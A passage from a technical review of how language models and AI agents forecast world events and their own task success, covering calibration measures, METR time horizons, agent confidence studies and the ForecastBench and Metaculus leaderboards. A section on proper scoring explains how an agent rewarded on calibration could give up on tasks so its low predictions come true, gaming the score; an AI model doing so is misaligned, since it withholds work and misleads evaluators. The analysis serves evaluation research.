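| Qwen, up to ten articles | 0.49 | +0.34 | 0.722 | 0.250 |
| Qwen, up to five articles, stricter | 0.39 | +0.24 | 0.744 | 0.184 |
| Hermes, no news | 0.42 | +0.27 | 0.719 | 0.192 |
| Hermes, up to ten articles | 0.48 | +0.33 | 0.750 | 0.226 |

News made both models slightly better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, but it also raised their forecasts, which were already too high. Giving Qwen up to ten articles raised its squared mean bias by 0.083, which accounts for most of the 0.091 increase in its Brier score. All five systems did worse than a constant forecast of 15%, which would have scored 0.127.

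Lu and Zhang also report that the average forecast was 0.20 with no retrieved documents and 0.46 with three to five. That comparison probably overstates the effect of news, because the two figures seem to come from different questions. Qwen averaged 0.33 over the full set without any news, so the 0.20 is presumably for questions on which the search found nothing relevant. Little may have been happening on those questions, which would make a low forecast reasonable. On the same 500 questions, adding news raised the average by 0.16 for Qwen and 0.06 for Hermes.

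Lu and Zhang call this tendency to expect "yes" an optimism bias, but "yes" can be a bad outcome. For example, one question was whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025.

Larger models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, on 150 questions from the first half of 2025, with and without ten news snippets. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered "no". Given headlines that such tariffs were likely, it switched to "yes". Karkar and Chopra attribute the error to the model giving too much weight to rumours and too little to how slowly institutions act.

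The study also describes a case in which a model changed a correct "yes" to "no" after it was given news, because it confused a research programme with a trucking show that has the same initials. The study reports only accuracy, Brier score and ECE, so it can't show whether news raised forecasts overall. The effect of news on accuracy varied by subject. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68% with news, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%. Each subject had 25 questions, so each of these changes amounts to only seven answers.

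Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, paired 203 Metaculus questions with 1,613 news items and found that small open-weight models changed their forecasts too little in response. The study judged this by how far the Metaculus community moved its own forecast, not by what eventually happened. A model can react too weakly to each item and still end up too high, especially if it starts too high, as both of Lu and Zhang's models did. Reacting too weakly also doesn't push forecasts in a fixed direction, since it leaves them too low after news that should raise them and too high after news that should lower them.

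### Changes of the wrong size

AI systems now run many machine learning experiments and need to judge which ones are worth the computing time. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 ideas for changing working solutions to eight machine learning competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score from each idea and the changed code. The researchers expressed score changes in standard deviations of the actual changes on the same task, and analysed the 269 ideas with usable results.

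Bansal and colleagues' results show little sign that the models predicted better scores than the experiments produced, as optimistic models would. When the researchers fitted a line to each model's predictions, the intercept was close to zero, so the models predicted almost no change from ideas that made no difference. They weren't noticeably more optimistic about their own ideas either. They predicted the right direction for 69 to 82% of the ideas.

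However, the lines were too flat. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted an improvement of about 1.2 when the actual improvement was 2. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. That is true when ideas are sorted by outcome, but even calibrated forecasts look too cautious when sorted this way, as with the best-selling and worst-selling supermarket products.

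A calibration test has to reverse the regression and predict the outcome from the forecast, as Mincer and Zarnowitz did. Multiplying the two slopes gives R², the share of variance that the line explains, so the published figures are enough to calculate the slope of the reversed regression.

| Model | R² | Slope of prediction on outcome | Slope of outcome on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
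| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

A calibrated forecaster would have a slope of 1 in the last column and a slope equal to R² in the column before it. All five models have slopes below 1 in the last column, so their predictions were too extreme. When Opus 5.5 predicts that one idea will beat another by 1, the actual difference averages 0.8. A researcher choosing between proposed experiments should therefore shrink the predicted differences, although the paper's description of the bias suggests enlarging them.

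### Does the direction change with the horizon?

In Prophet Arena, models forecast each event several times. Yang and colleagues used 1,367 events that had resolved by 11 October 2025, covering 72,136 yes-or-no markets, and gave every model the same news sources and market prices. They found that models incorporate new information more slowly than the markets do as resolution approaches.

Differential decay is a loss of accuracy relative to the market as resolution approaches, and it can occur without optimism or pessimism. Suppose a model and a market both give a probability of 0.5 to each of two events, only one of which will happen. Shortly before resolution, the market has moved to 0.9 for the event that will happen and 0.1 for the other, while the model has only reached 0.7 and 0.3. The model's Brier score is then 0.09 and the market's is 0.01, but both have a mean bias of zero.

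For some of Prophet Arena's events, the mean bias can't change with the horizon. Exactly one team wins the NBA championship, so if a model's probabilities for the teams add up to 1, the mean bias is zero at every horizon, however bad the forecasts are. Measuring optimism on such an event would require first deciding which winner counts as favourable. The mean bias can change on events where several markets can resolve "yes", such as which people the US president will officially meet in a given year.

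Wu and colleagues' date questions don't settle the matter either, because the model has to predict the horizon. Sorting the advances by when they appeared would again be sorting by outcome.

The Survprompt study of cancer patients gives clearer evidence, because it compared forecasts for the same patients at many fixed dates. GPT-5.6-Sol's pessimism about survival grew with the horizon for nearly every cancer. The bias didn't change direction, so the study doesn't show the reversal that a shared half-life would produce.

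### Do the results conflict?

A model can look optimistic in one study and pessimistic in another without contradiction if the studies measure different things. GPT-5.4 has a Skew of +10.0 on OptimismBench, which means that its estimates of success and failure add up to 110 on average. It also dated scientific advances 9.5 months too late when its dates were compared with outcomes.

The studies that used outcomes are easier to compare when each result is expressed as a forecast of change.

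| Change | How often it happened | Forecasts of the favourable outcome | Change expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientific advance appears | Always, because of how the researchers chose the questions | Pessimistic | Too late |
| A cancer trial stops early | 25% | Pessimistic | Too often |
| A cancer patient dies | Varied by cancer and horizon | Pessimistic at long horizons | Too soon |
| A prediction-market question resolves "yes" | 15% | No favourable outcome named | Too often |

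The first three results all show pessimism, but the models expected change too late in science and too readily in medicine. A general belief that the world changes slowly would explain only the first row, while general pessimism would fit the first three but has no bearing on the fourth.

A shared-rate error might fit better, since it would make a forecaster over-predict slow changes and under-predict fast ones. In the table, the models over-predicted the two changes that happened in a minority of cases and were late on the one that always happened. But a forecaster with correct beliefs about how fast things change would produce much the same pattern by pulling every probability towards 0.5. The selection of questions could also produce the first row even if the models made no errors. The studies also used mostly different models and gave them different information.

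None of these studies varied the speed of change while holding everything else fixed. Wu and colleagues come closest, because the advances they studied span eight disciplines. Their date scores range from about 0.2 in chemistry to nearly 0.5 in AI, where 1 means the exact month, but the scores don't measure whether the dates were too early or too late, and the fields differ in much more than speed. Bini and colleagues varied persistence directly, but in artificial series. To test the effect of speed on forecasts of real events, researchers would need to sort conditions into fast and slow beforehand, then ask the same model the same question about both groups, with the same deadlines and the same outcome named as favourable.

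## How should an AI system's predictions of its own success be scored?

When an AI agent predicts its own success, an evaluator can repeat a task many times and set longer or shorter tasks. Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so task length can take the place of time in a decay curve. Evaluators don't have this control over an event such as a ceasefire, because they can't rerun it or choose how fast it decays.

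### Task length as decay

Length here means the time a skilled person would need, which can differ greatly from the time the agent takes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If h is the agent's half-life, its chance of completing a task of length L is

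S(L) = 2^(−L/h)

This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps, any of which could end the attempt. Doubling the length would then square the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete a quarter of its two-day tasks.

In this model, the half-life equals the "50% time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time, and also gives an 80% horizon. If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

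Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, S(L) = 2^(−(L/h)^k). The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people.

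METR fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of failure rise by a fixed factor each time the task length doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6, or a factor of about 1.8. METR considers the link between task length and success too weak for a meaningful time horizon if the factor is below 1.28 for more than half the models on a benchmark.

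| Curve | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 0.20 | 23% |

The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well but give different predictions for very short tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

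A falling failure rate doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work. Ord pointed out in 2025 that some tasks may be easier per minute than others, and that a mixture of them would show a falling rate for the same reason that a mixture of truces and governments does.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that more flexible curves predicted held-out results better than a straight line on METR's logistic scale, under a set of proper scoring rules. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises close to steadily elsewhere, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

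Published time horizons are uncertain, especially for recent models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human task times used to calculate horizons add to the uncertainty, since 29% of them are expert estimates rather than measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 but barely change how fast horizons double. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An evaluator should therefore compare an agent's predictions with its results on the same tasks, not with a published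 horizon.

### Opposite errors in level and length

An agent might have a true chance of 2^(−L/2) of completing a task of L hours, a half-life of two hours, but predict 0.8 × 2^(−L/4). The factor of 0.8 is an error of level, as if one task in five were hopeless however short it was. The predicted half-life of four hours is an error of decay, because it implies a failure rate per hour that is half the true rate.

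| Task length | True success rate | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.92 | 0.77 | −0.15 |
| 1 hour | 0.71 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| 2 hours | 0.50 | 0.57 | +0.07 |
| 4 hours | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| 8 hours | 0.06 | 0.20 | +0.14 |

Success is the favourable outcome, so the agent is pessimistic about short tasks and optimistic about long ones. The predicted and true success curves cross at about 1.3 hours, where both equal 0.64, so different summaries can give conflicting results. The agent's predicted 50% horizon is 2.7 hours and the true one is 2 hours, which looks optimistic. Its true 80% horizon is 39 minutes, but it never predicts an 80% chance of success at any task length, which looks very pessimistic.

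The mix of task lengths decides the headline figure. In a test made up only of 15-minute and 4-hour tasks, the same agent gets these results:

| Share of 15-minute tasks | Average prediction | Success rate | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.78 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.38 | +0.09 |

A developer who replaces an easy benchmark with a harder one could therefore report that an agent has become overoptimistic even though its beliefs haven't changed. With equal numbers of tasks of each length, the mean bias is zero, and a regression of outcomes on predictions has a slope of 1.8. That slope would suggest that the predictions are too close to their average, and neither figure would show that length is involved.

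To recover both errors, the evaluator can add length to the recalibration regression:

ln(success rate) = ln(prediction) + a + bL

Here a corrects the level and b corrects the decay. In the example, a is −ln 0.8, or +0.22, and b is −(ln 2)/4, or −0.17 per hour. The evaluator should therefore multiply every prediction by 1.25, and then by 0.84 for each hour of the task. For a 4-hour task, a prediction of 0.40 becomes 0.50 and then 0.25, which is correct.

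The regression needs few tasks. With fifty of each length, a would be about 4.6 standard errors from zero and b about 2.6. The mean bias is zero, so adding tasks would not make it detectable. A logistic version keeps the corrected probabilities below 1 and comes close to the right answer here if it uses the logarithm of length.

The log rate ratio d worked for ceasefires, but it is misleading when the predictions have a level error, because its formula requires the predicted curve to start at 1. The agent's true d is −0.69, since its predicted failure rate is half the true rate. However, d comes out as +1.12 when calculated from the 15-minute tasks alone and −0.41 from the 4-hour tasks alone. A change of sign between task lengths is a reason to fit a separate level.

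Language models often make errors of level, predicting too high or too low overall, when they forecast things other than their own success. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) asked four older models to predict facts about people and other cases in 31 datasets. Many calibration curves lay entirely above or below the diagonal, even where the models ranked cases well. Ren and colleagues also described each dataset to the models and asked them how well they would do on it. These self-assessments were a less reliable guide to performance than the spread of the models' predictions.

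### Predictions before, during and after a task

The same agent can also look optimistic at one stage of a task and pessimistic at another. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial software changes. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the task, it could read the code but not run it. During the task, it saw the work so far, and afterwards it reviewed the proposed change. In a final version, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

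| Time of prediction | GPT-5.2-Codex, mean bias | Gemini 3 Pro, mean bias | Claude Opus 4.5, mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | +0.35 | +0.77 | +0.37 |
| A quarter of the way through | +0.32 | +0.65 | +0.31 |
| Halfway | +0.28 | +0.58 | +0.10 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | +0.12 | +0.45 | −0.10 |
| Afterwards | +0.39 | +0.55 | +0.34 |
| Afterwards, looking for bugs | +0.26 | +0.40 | +0.20 |

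Kaddour and colleagues call this overconfidence, but the figures measure optimism. Claude Opus 4.5 went from clear optimism to mild pessimism and back. ECE, which ignores direction, rose only from 0.19 halfway through to 0.21 at three-quarters, despite the change of sign.

Someone who didn't know the outcomes could still tell from the drift alone that the predictions were faulty. The tasks are the same at every stage, so a calibrated forecaster's average should stay near 27%, with its predictions rising on some tasks and falling on others. Claude's average fell from 58% to 17%, and its predictions fell on 97% of the tasks. They fell slightly more on the tasks it completed (by 46 percentage points) than on those it failed (by 38).

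Correcting for the stage of the task would be difficult in practice, because nobody knows that an agent is three-quarters of the way through until it has finished.

Most of the error in the Brier scores comes from the mean bias. Before the task, Gemini's predictions averaged 99% and scored 0.77. Almost all of that score comes from the squared mean bias (0.59) and the uncertainty in the outcomes (0.17). For all three models, a constant forecast at the true success rate would have scored between 0.17 and 0.23, better than any of the predictions made before or after the task.

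Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether the bug-hunting prompt made the predictions more informative or merely lowered them all. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered predictions by 0.11 on tasks the agent had completed and by 0.12 on those it had failed, so the gain came only from lowering predictions overall. For Claude, the reductions were 0.08 and 0.16, and for Gemini, 0.05 and 0.18. The larger reductions on failed tasks suggest better discrimination between success and failure, but with 100 tasks, chance could explain the differences (p = 0.09 and 0.18).

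In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning for this test, since a model could otherwise solve the task first and then "predict" its success.

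They then gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new prediction after each tool call, such as reading a file or running a test. All the Claude Sonnet models became more optimistic as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less optimistic. The Sonnet models' discrimination rose at first and then fell below its starting point, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail, where it eventually caught up.

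The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the working agent for the prediction, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer. Any of these differences could explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other.

### Ranking tasks and ranking attempts

An agent can get a good AUROC for self-predictions by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones, or by detecting when an attempt is going badly. For example, an agent might succeed in eight of ten attempts at an easy task and two of ten at a hard one. If it predicts a 0.8 chance of success for every easy attempt and 0.2 for every hard one, its AUROC is 0.80 over all twenty attempts but 0.5 within each task, because successes and failures at the same task get the same prediction.

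The pooled figure is useful for deciding which tasks to give the agent, and the within-task figure for deciding whether to stop an attempt. Both measure discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from metacognitive calibration.

Step-by-step predictions add another complication, the number of steps already taken. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 128 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. After each action, the agent stated its confidence that the attempt would succeed. Hathidara compared these confidence scores with a rule that uses only the step number and gives every later step a lower score.

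| Steps compared | Stated confidence, AUROC | Step count alone, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All steps, pooled | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| All steps, within the same task | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| First three steps, pooled | 0.689 | 0.499 |
| Same task and same step number | 0.633 | 0.5 by construction |

Over a whole attempt, the step count ranked the agent's attempts better than its stated confidence did, because failed attempts were longer. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but they supplied only about 6% of the steps, which implies that failures were roughly four times as long. Almost all late steps therefore came from failures, so a rule that gives late steps a lower chance of success scores well over the whole attempt. The rule gives no early warning, since it scored only 0.499 on the first three steps. At the same step of the same task, the agent's confidence did contain some information, though few tasks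 had both successes and failures to compare (20 when Hathidara compared all steps).

Long failures also affect the measured bias. An agent that said 20% at every step would have a mean bias of zero if each attempt counted once, but +0.14 if each step counted once, because most steps come from failures. Counting by step penalises the agent for not losing confidence as an attempt gets longer. The evaluator may want that, but the result isn't comparable with a per-attempt figure.

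Hathidara then trained the agent with rewards for completing the task and for accurate confidence. In four versions, ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that most of this improvement came from learning how rarely steps belong to a success. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054. The agent did recognise hard tasks earlier, but it didn't become detectably better at telling its good attempts at a task from its bad ones. Pooled AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a second game, TextWorld, training raised within-task AUROC by 0.07 when measured over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

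Part of the remaining bias probably came from the reward. Two versions included a small bonus for confidence near 50%, to keep the agent from always answering 0 or 100. This makes the reward improper, because an agent that believes its chance of success is q does best by reporting (q + 0.2)/1.4, which is 18% when q is 5.7%. Average confidence was 16% in these two versions and 8 to 9% in the two that instead rewarded a spread of answers.

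### When the prediction changes the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, an agent's prediction of its own success can affect the outcome, because the agent may decline a task it expects to fail or stop trying halfway through.

Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, which they could accept or decline. Each accepted contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the tasks were chosen so that the model could complete half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although it hardly improved at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' choices were consistent with their stated probabilities, so it was their optimism that cost them money.

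The evaluator has to decide how to score declined tasks. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of success on every task but predicts 0.7 for half of them and 0.3 for the rest, and accepts only the first half. Its mean bias is zero over all the tasks but +0.2 over the accepted ones, because it never attempts the tasks it underrates. If the evaluator counts declined tasks as failures, the mean bias over all the tasks becomes +0.25. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the prediction on every contract, accepted or declined, against whether the model could do the task.

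Giving up is harder to deal with, because it undermines proper scoring itself. A proper score makes honesty the best policy for a given chance of success. If reporting p leads to a success rate of g(p), the expected Brier score is

(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p))

and the agent can now improve the second term as well as the first. Say that it abandons any task on which its confidence is below 0.3 and otherwise succeeds 60% of the time. A report of 0.6 is then perfectly calibrated, and so is a report of 0, because the agent makes it come true. The honest attempt has an expected score of 0.24, while certain failure scores a perfect 0. An agent that cared only about its Brier score would give up on everything it wasn't sure to complete, and no calibration measure would show anything wrong.

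Rewarding success as well can remove this incentive if the weights are right. Let the agent earn 1 for completing the task, plus w times one minus its Brier score. If its chance of success is q, trying and reporting honestly earns more than giving up by

q × (1 − w(1 − q))

When w is 1, this is always positive, so the agent never gains by giving up. When w is 2, the agent does better by giving up whenever its chance of success is below one half. Hathidara gave the two rewards equal weight in the live training, and the agent's success rate in ALFWorld stayed between 19 and 20%, about the same as before. Developers who increase the weight on calibration should check that the success rate hasn't fallen.

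For evaluation, a simpler solution is to ask a different agent from the one doing the work for the prediction. Kaddour and colleagues generated the attempts first, then collected estimates from separate agents. This measures how well the model can judge its own work, but not whether a working agent acts on its judgement. An evaluator who wants the agent's own predictions as it works can compare its success rate with and without the request for them.

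Human operators can create the same problem by acting on the predictions. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 attempts a 10% chance of success, and the operator stops them all, though 40 would have succeeded. The records show 100 failures, so the agent looks 10 percentage points too optimistic when it was 30 points too pessimistic. The operator can estimate the true error by letting a random fifth of the low-confidence attempts continue. About eight of those 20 would succeed, compared with the two the agent predicted.

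## Can a leaderboard tell these errors apart?

On a public leaderboard for forecasts of world events, systems that enter at different times answer different questions, because a question stops being a test once its answer is known. A developer comparing versions of an agent can instead give them all the same tasks. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with top human forecasters, corrects statistically for the difference in questions, but its headline score has no sign, so it can't separate optimism from pessimism.

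### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which releases 500 yes-or-no questions about future events every two weeks. Half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as Wikipedia, Yahoo! Finance and a database of armed conflicts. One example is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later.

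Forecasters give one probability for each market question. For each dataset question they give up to eight, for dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead, so a question about a world record can supply several points on a decay curve. The overall score is the average of the market score and the dataset score. The human benchmark comes from about 40 superforecasters who answered a sample of 200 questions in July 2024 and haven't forecast for the published comparison since.

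### Adjusting for difficulty

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe how ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions. It estimates each question's difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's Brier score. For dataset questions, the estimate comes from a two-way fixed effects model:

Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + random error

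Suppose forecaster A scores 0.10 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2, while B scores 0.25 on question 2 and 0.05 on question 3. Both average 0.15. But B did worse by 0.05 on question 2, the only one they share, so the model estimates that B is 0.05 worse overall and that B's good score on question 3 is due to the question being easy.

Two forecasters who answered no questions in common can still be compared through others who share questions with each. GPT-4.5, released in 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between them therefore depends entirely on intermediate models.

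For market questions, the main leaderboard uses the market's own squared error as the difficulty. If the price implied a probability of 0.8 and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who said 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.09 and an adjusted score of +0.05. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports the organisers' reason for this choice. Systems on the main leaderboard can use tools and look up prices, so the price on the day forecasts are due is a fair standard for them. A second leaderboard, for models without such help, uses two-way fixed effects for market questions too, but the organisers plan to retire it. In their simulations, rankings from this adjustment had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores.

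### The Brier Index

ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all the questions back to the adjusted score and converts the result to a scale on which higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster gets an index of 100, one who always says 50% gets 50, and one who is always certain and wrong gets 0. In August 2026, the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions was −0.0173 and the average difficulty was 0.0769. The sum is 0.0596, its square root is 0.244, and the index is 75.6.

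Equal improvements in Brier score don't add equal amounts to the index, which isn't a percentage of correct answers. Improving a Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point, while improving it from 0.10 to 0.09 adds 1.6. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, where the change of scale alone moved their projected date for AI systems to match superforecasters from March to May 2027.

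They also corrected a claim that the index is strictly proper. For a single question, it depends on the absolute error, which rewards a forecaster for answering 0 or 1. This incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears with ten independent questions. The index also leaves the ranking unchanged, because ForecastBench converts the average score rather than each question's score.

The index can't separate bias from overconfidence any better than the Brier score can. The "too extreme", "too high" and "too low" forecasters from the earlier example would all get an index of 50. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs the individual forecasts, which ForecastBench publishes.

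Comparing index values from different dates is also risky. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall to a 37% rise in the average difficulty of the question pool.

### Who is ahead?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on the kinds of questions these contests ask. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time for Cassi and 14 to 16% of the time for the others.

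Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, with an index of 76.6 against 75.6 by August. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. The institute cautions against reading this as an AI lead, because the confidence intervals overlap so much that parity is the better interpretation.

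Metaculus gives AI systems and people the same questions, so it does not need to adjust for difficulty. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
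|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was 0.3%, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the test can't rule out a lead of about six points for either side.

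When Wilson ranked people and bots together, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. Alexander sees the open problem as how far this success extends to other kinds of question, such as what would happen if a policy changed.

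### What difficulty adjustment leaves in

Two forecasters can swap places on a leaderboard because the mix of questions changed. In the earlier example, truces have a half-life of three months and governments have a half-life of twelve. One forecaster assumes three months for both, and another assumes twelve. At a horizon of six months, the first gives every condition a 0.25 chance of still holding and the second gives 0.71, so each is exactly right about one group and wrong by 0.46 about the other.

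The table gives their excess Brier scores, which are the amounts by which they do worse than someone who knows both half-lives.

| Share of truces in the test | Three-month forecaster | Twelve-month forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| 20% | 0.167 | 0.042 |

Adjusting for each question's difficulty doesn't help tell these errors apart. If the market's forecasts use the correct half-lives for both truces and governments, subtracting its score leaves exactly the figures in the table. Fixed effects can account for truces being harder to forecast than governments for everyone, but not for truces being easy for one forecaster and hard for another.

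Comparing two forecasters through a third has the same weakness. Suppose the three-month and twelve-month forecasters never answer the same questions, but each shares a set with a third forecaster, who assumes six months for everything. If 80% of the questions in each set are about truces, the three-month forecaster leads by 0.125. If 80% of the twelve-month forecaster's questions are about governments instead, the lead shrinks to 0.012. On a balanced test, the two forecasters tie.

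*An IRT forecasting model* likewise warns that people's average Brier scores depend on which events they choose to forecast. It proposes estimating each person's expertise together with each event's difficulty and discrimination. But a single estimate of expertise can't show that a forecaster is right about truces but wrong about governments.

Dominus found signs of this dependence in ForecastBench's market questions. When the market's Brier score on a question was higher by 0.10, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.07, so forecasters did better relative to the market on questions where the market scored worse. The average adjusted score differed by 0.035 between questions where the price was least certain and those where it was most certain, which is twice the superforecasters' margin over the market.

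However, it hardly affects the superforecasters' own result. Strong forecasters' scores vary less with the market's uncertainty, and correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their adjusted score by only 0.0006. Dominus sorted questions by price, not by how fast their outcomes change, so the result doesn't rule out a reversal like the one in the table.

### Criticism of the question mix

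Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, has published several criticisms of the comparison. In April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, and that these skewed towards the shortest horizons and towards dataset questions, where AI systems benefit from plentiful historical data.

Weighting the market and dataset scores equally addresses part of this problem because it keeps dataset questions from dominating the overall score. But it also makes that score depend heavily on a few dozen market outcomes. By August 2026, the superforecasters' market score was based on 57 resolved questions and their dataset score on 521, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each dataset question.

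The weighting doesn't correct for horizon. A new system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after making its forecasts, when only the 7-day and 30-day dates have passed, while dates up to a year ahead have passed for the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts. A system whose bias grows with the horizon, as GPT-5.6-Sol's did for cancer survival, would look better at first than it should. Bastani and colleagues chose 50 days because their analysis showed that rankings take about that long to become reliable, but a stable ranking can still be a poor guide to forecasts for next year. Another problem is that some market questions can resolve early in only one direction.

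Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human benchmark dates from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better. The institute had already acknowledged that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions answered with quantiles.

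The two organisations also disagree about what the market questions test. The institute considers them a closer test of human forecasting skill because they often require judgement about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some are "dataset questions in market clothing", such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

### What a market score measures

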